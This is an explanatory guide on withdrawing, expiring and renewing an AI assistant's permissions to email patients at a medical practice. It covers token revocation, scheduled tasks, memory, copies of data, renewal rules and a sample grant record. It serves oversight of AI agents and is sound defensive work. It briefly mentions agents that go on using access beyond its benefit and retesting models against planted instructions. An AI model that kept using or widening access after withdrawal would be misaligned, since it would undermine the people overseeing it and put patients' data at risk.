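1. **Revoke the token at Google.** Disconnecting inside the assistant may delete only the provider's copy. OAuth often uses a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token that obtains new ones, so both have to stop working. Otherwise, an access token with 40 minutes left could still allow 40 emails at one a minute.
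2. **Stop running tasks and delete scheduled ones.** A scheduled task can have a permission of its own, because Anthropic lets users choose "Allow for all scheduled runs". Changing the main setting might not make it obvious that this permission exists.
3. **Close old sessions.** If an old session keeps its permissions, as Michael and Roesner found, someone has to delete it or remove its access.
4. **Clear the memory.** The assistant may remember patients' details or an instruction to keep sending reminders. According to Anthropic, Claude's users can edit or delete each item it remembers, and it leaves out topics such as health unless they choose otherwise.
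5. **Deal with copies.** The assistant may have saved patient lists in a shared folder or passed them to another agent. The provider's logs and backups may contain more. The practice should get a deletion date for each copy it doesn't need to keep.
6. **Try to use the access.** Michael and Roesner repeated their original request after each revocation to see whether it failed. The provider should likewise have the assistant try to email a test address, then add the result to the grant record.

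Closing one session rarely does all this. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that connectors stay linked across sessions and devices. Anthropic saves the files Claude delivers to the user but doesn't keep other working files after the session. When a user deletes a task, it disappears from the history immediately, and Anthropic deletes it from its servers within 30 days.

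A connection can also cover more than the manager wants to withdraw. Dropbox tells users to connect once for Claude's website, desktop app, Cowork and Claude Code, so they should check which of these they still need before disconnecting. At the practice, the Google connection lets the assistant read the inbox and send email. If the manager wants to stop only the sending, the provider should block the sending tool immediately, revoke the whole connection, and ask her to reconnect with read-only access.

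A permission tied to a task would be easier to withdraw. IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026) gives an example where cancelling a task ends all its permissions, and Chen and colleagues list this kind of revocation among the requirements for agents. Cancelling "fill Thursday's slot" would then not affect the daily reminders.

The software should also tell the agent that its permission has ended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* found in experiments that notices and status tools helped agents follow the rules. An agent told that its permission has ended can report the unfinished work and is less likely to waste time on attempts that the service will refuse.

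#### What nobody can take back

Withdrawal affects only future actions. The practice can't undo a morning that a patient lost to a wrong appointment time. If the agent sent a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the practice can't make the stranger forget it, and although it can ask them to delete the message, it can't confirm that they did.

The settings page should therefore avoid phrases such as "Remove all access and data". It could show the manager this message: "The assistant can no longer send email. The 640 emails it has already sent will stay in patients' inboxes."

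### When access should end without a request

Few managers will remember to withdraw a permission that causes no trouble. Software can prompt them, or end the access itself, in three ways:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Access everyone has forgotten | Changes before the date |
| Removal of unused access | Access with no current benefit | Access the agent uses without needing it |
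| Renewal on change | A grant that no longer matches what the manager approved | Gradual growth, and changes nobody detects |

**Expiry** is the easiest to explain, but if nobody notices the date, patients who expect reminders could miss appointments when the emails stop. The software should warn the manager two weeks ahead and, on the last day, tell the front desk to take over the reminders.

**Removing unused access** is familiar from phones. Since Android 11, released in 2020, Android has reset the sensitive permissions of apps that people haven't used for a few months, and Google later extended this to older versions. The app requests the permissions again if the person returns to it. This should cause little inconvenience, which is a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't show how much harm the method prevents.

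The method needs a different definition of "unused" for an agent. A phone app usually becomes unused when its owner stops opening it, but an agent can keep using a capability that no longer benefits anyone. For example, the assistant might still check the waiting list every night even though in December the front desk stopped using the list to fill slots. The software should count results that someone used, such as an offer a patient accepted, and ignore the assistant's own lookups.

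**Renewal on change** means asking for approval again when a capability no longer matches what the manager approved. Liccardi and colleagues' repeated check of phone apps suggests that such changes aren't rare. The Microsoft 365 connector for Claude shows how renewal can work. In July 2026 it gained tools for sending email and changing files. According to Anthropic, an administrator had to consent to the larger set of permissions and switch the new tools on before anyone could use them, while reading and searching worked as before.

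#### Which changes deserve a question

If a provider asked for renewal after every change, the manager would soon click "Renew" out of habit. Model changes alone would prompt too many requests. Anthropic announced 11 model launches between February 5 and October 7, 2026, including five versions of Opus. Providers may also have to switch models suddenly, as when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. It began restoring access on July 1.

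Suppose the practice eventually has six grants. Each expires every three months, each connector changes five times a year, and the provider changes its model five times. Separate questions for every grant and change would come to

6 × (4 + 5 + 5) = 84

a year. If the manager instead reviewed all six grants together four times a year, and only three changes widened the assistant's access, she would face seven occasions. The figures are invented, but the saving comes from asking only when her answer could reasonably differ from last time.

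| Change | What the provider does | Does it ask the manager? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool version with the same abilities | Checks the tool again and updates the record | No, but the digest mentions it |
| New tool version that can do more | Blocks the new ability | Yes, if the practice needs it |
| New owner of the connector or provider | Pauses the connection until it has checked the new owner | Yes |
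| New purpose, such as marketing | Treats it as a new request | Yes, and the practice reviews its legal basis |
| New model | Repeats its tests and restores the trial limits for a while | No, but it tells her |
| New combination with another capability | Runs the combination check | Yes, unless it has to block the combination |

The manager can't judge whether a new model is better at resisting planted instructions, so asking her would only shift responsibility to her. Returning to 20 reminders a day protects patients while the provider watches how the new model behaves. A new owner is different, because the manager may have reasons not to trust a particular company with her patients' messages.

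The renewal screen should begin with what has changed, then give the number of emails, the known mistakes and any access that brought no benefit. The choices could be "Renew", "Renew without cancelled-slot offers" and "End now", laid out as fairly as those on the original approval screen. Months without a known problem will still make "Renew" tempting, so the list of mistakes should include those the provider found but the manager missed.

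### The practice's grant record

The finished record fits on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question on the screen | "Let the assistant email patients your front desk has confirmed?" (version 3, text and picture saved) |
| Answer | "Allow until March 31". The other option was "Don't allow" |
| Approved by | The practice manager, from her own account, on December 1, 2026 |
| On whose behalf | The practice. This record isn't evidence of any patient's consent |
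| Purpose | Confirm and move appointments, and offer cancelled slots |
| Allowed without a question | Standard reminders that match the calendar |
| Allowed after approval | Replies in free text, and each plan for offering a cancelled slot |
| Limits | Confirmed patients only, and 20 reminders a day during the trial. The provider's software enforces both |
| Not allowed | Email anyone else, delete email, change appointments or issue refunds |
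| Worst result shown | A reply could include another patient's details if the manager misses the mistake |
| Can the practice undo it? | No. Nobody can take back an email after it arrives |
| Combination check | Blocked email to any address. Approved the version limited to confirmed patients |
| Tools and model | Tool list and model version saved with this record |
| Patients' information | Legal basis and privacy notice checked by the practice before approval |
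| Who can change it | Anyone at the front desk can pause it. Only the manager can restart it, loosen a limit or renew it |
| How to end it | Settings, then Assistant, then Email. If that fails, disconnect the assistant in the Google account |
| Changes since approval | None |

The record also lists the dates on which the manager has something to decide:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 29, 2026 | The four-week trial ends. She can loosen one limit or keep them all |
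| March 1, 2027 | She compares the latest month with the first and removes access that nobody benefits from |
| March 17, 2027 | The software warns her that the permission ends in two weeks |
| March 31, 2027 | Sending stops unless she has renewed it, and the front desk takes over the reminders |

If the practice later wants the assistant to issue refunds, that request gets its own approval screen, record and end date. The manager can then withdraw permission for refunds without stopping the reminders.
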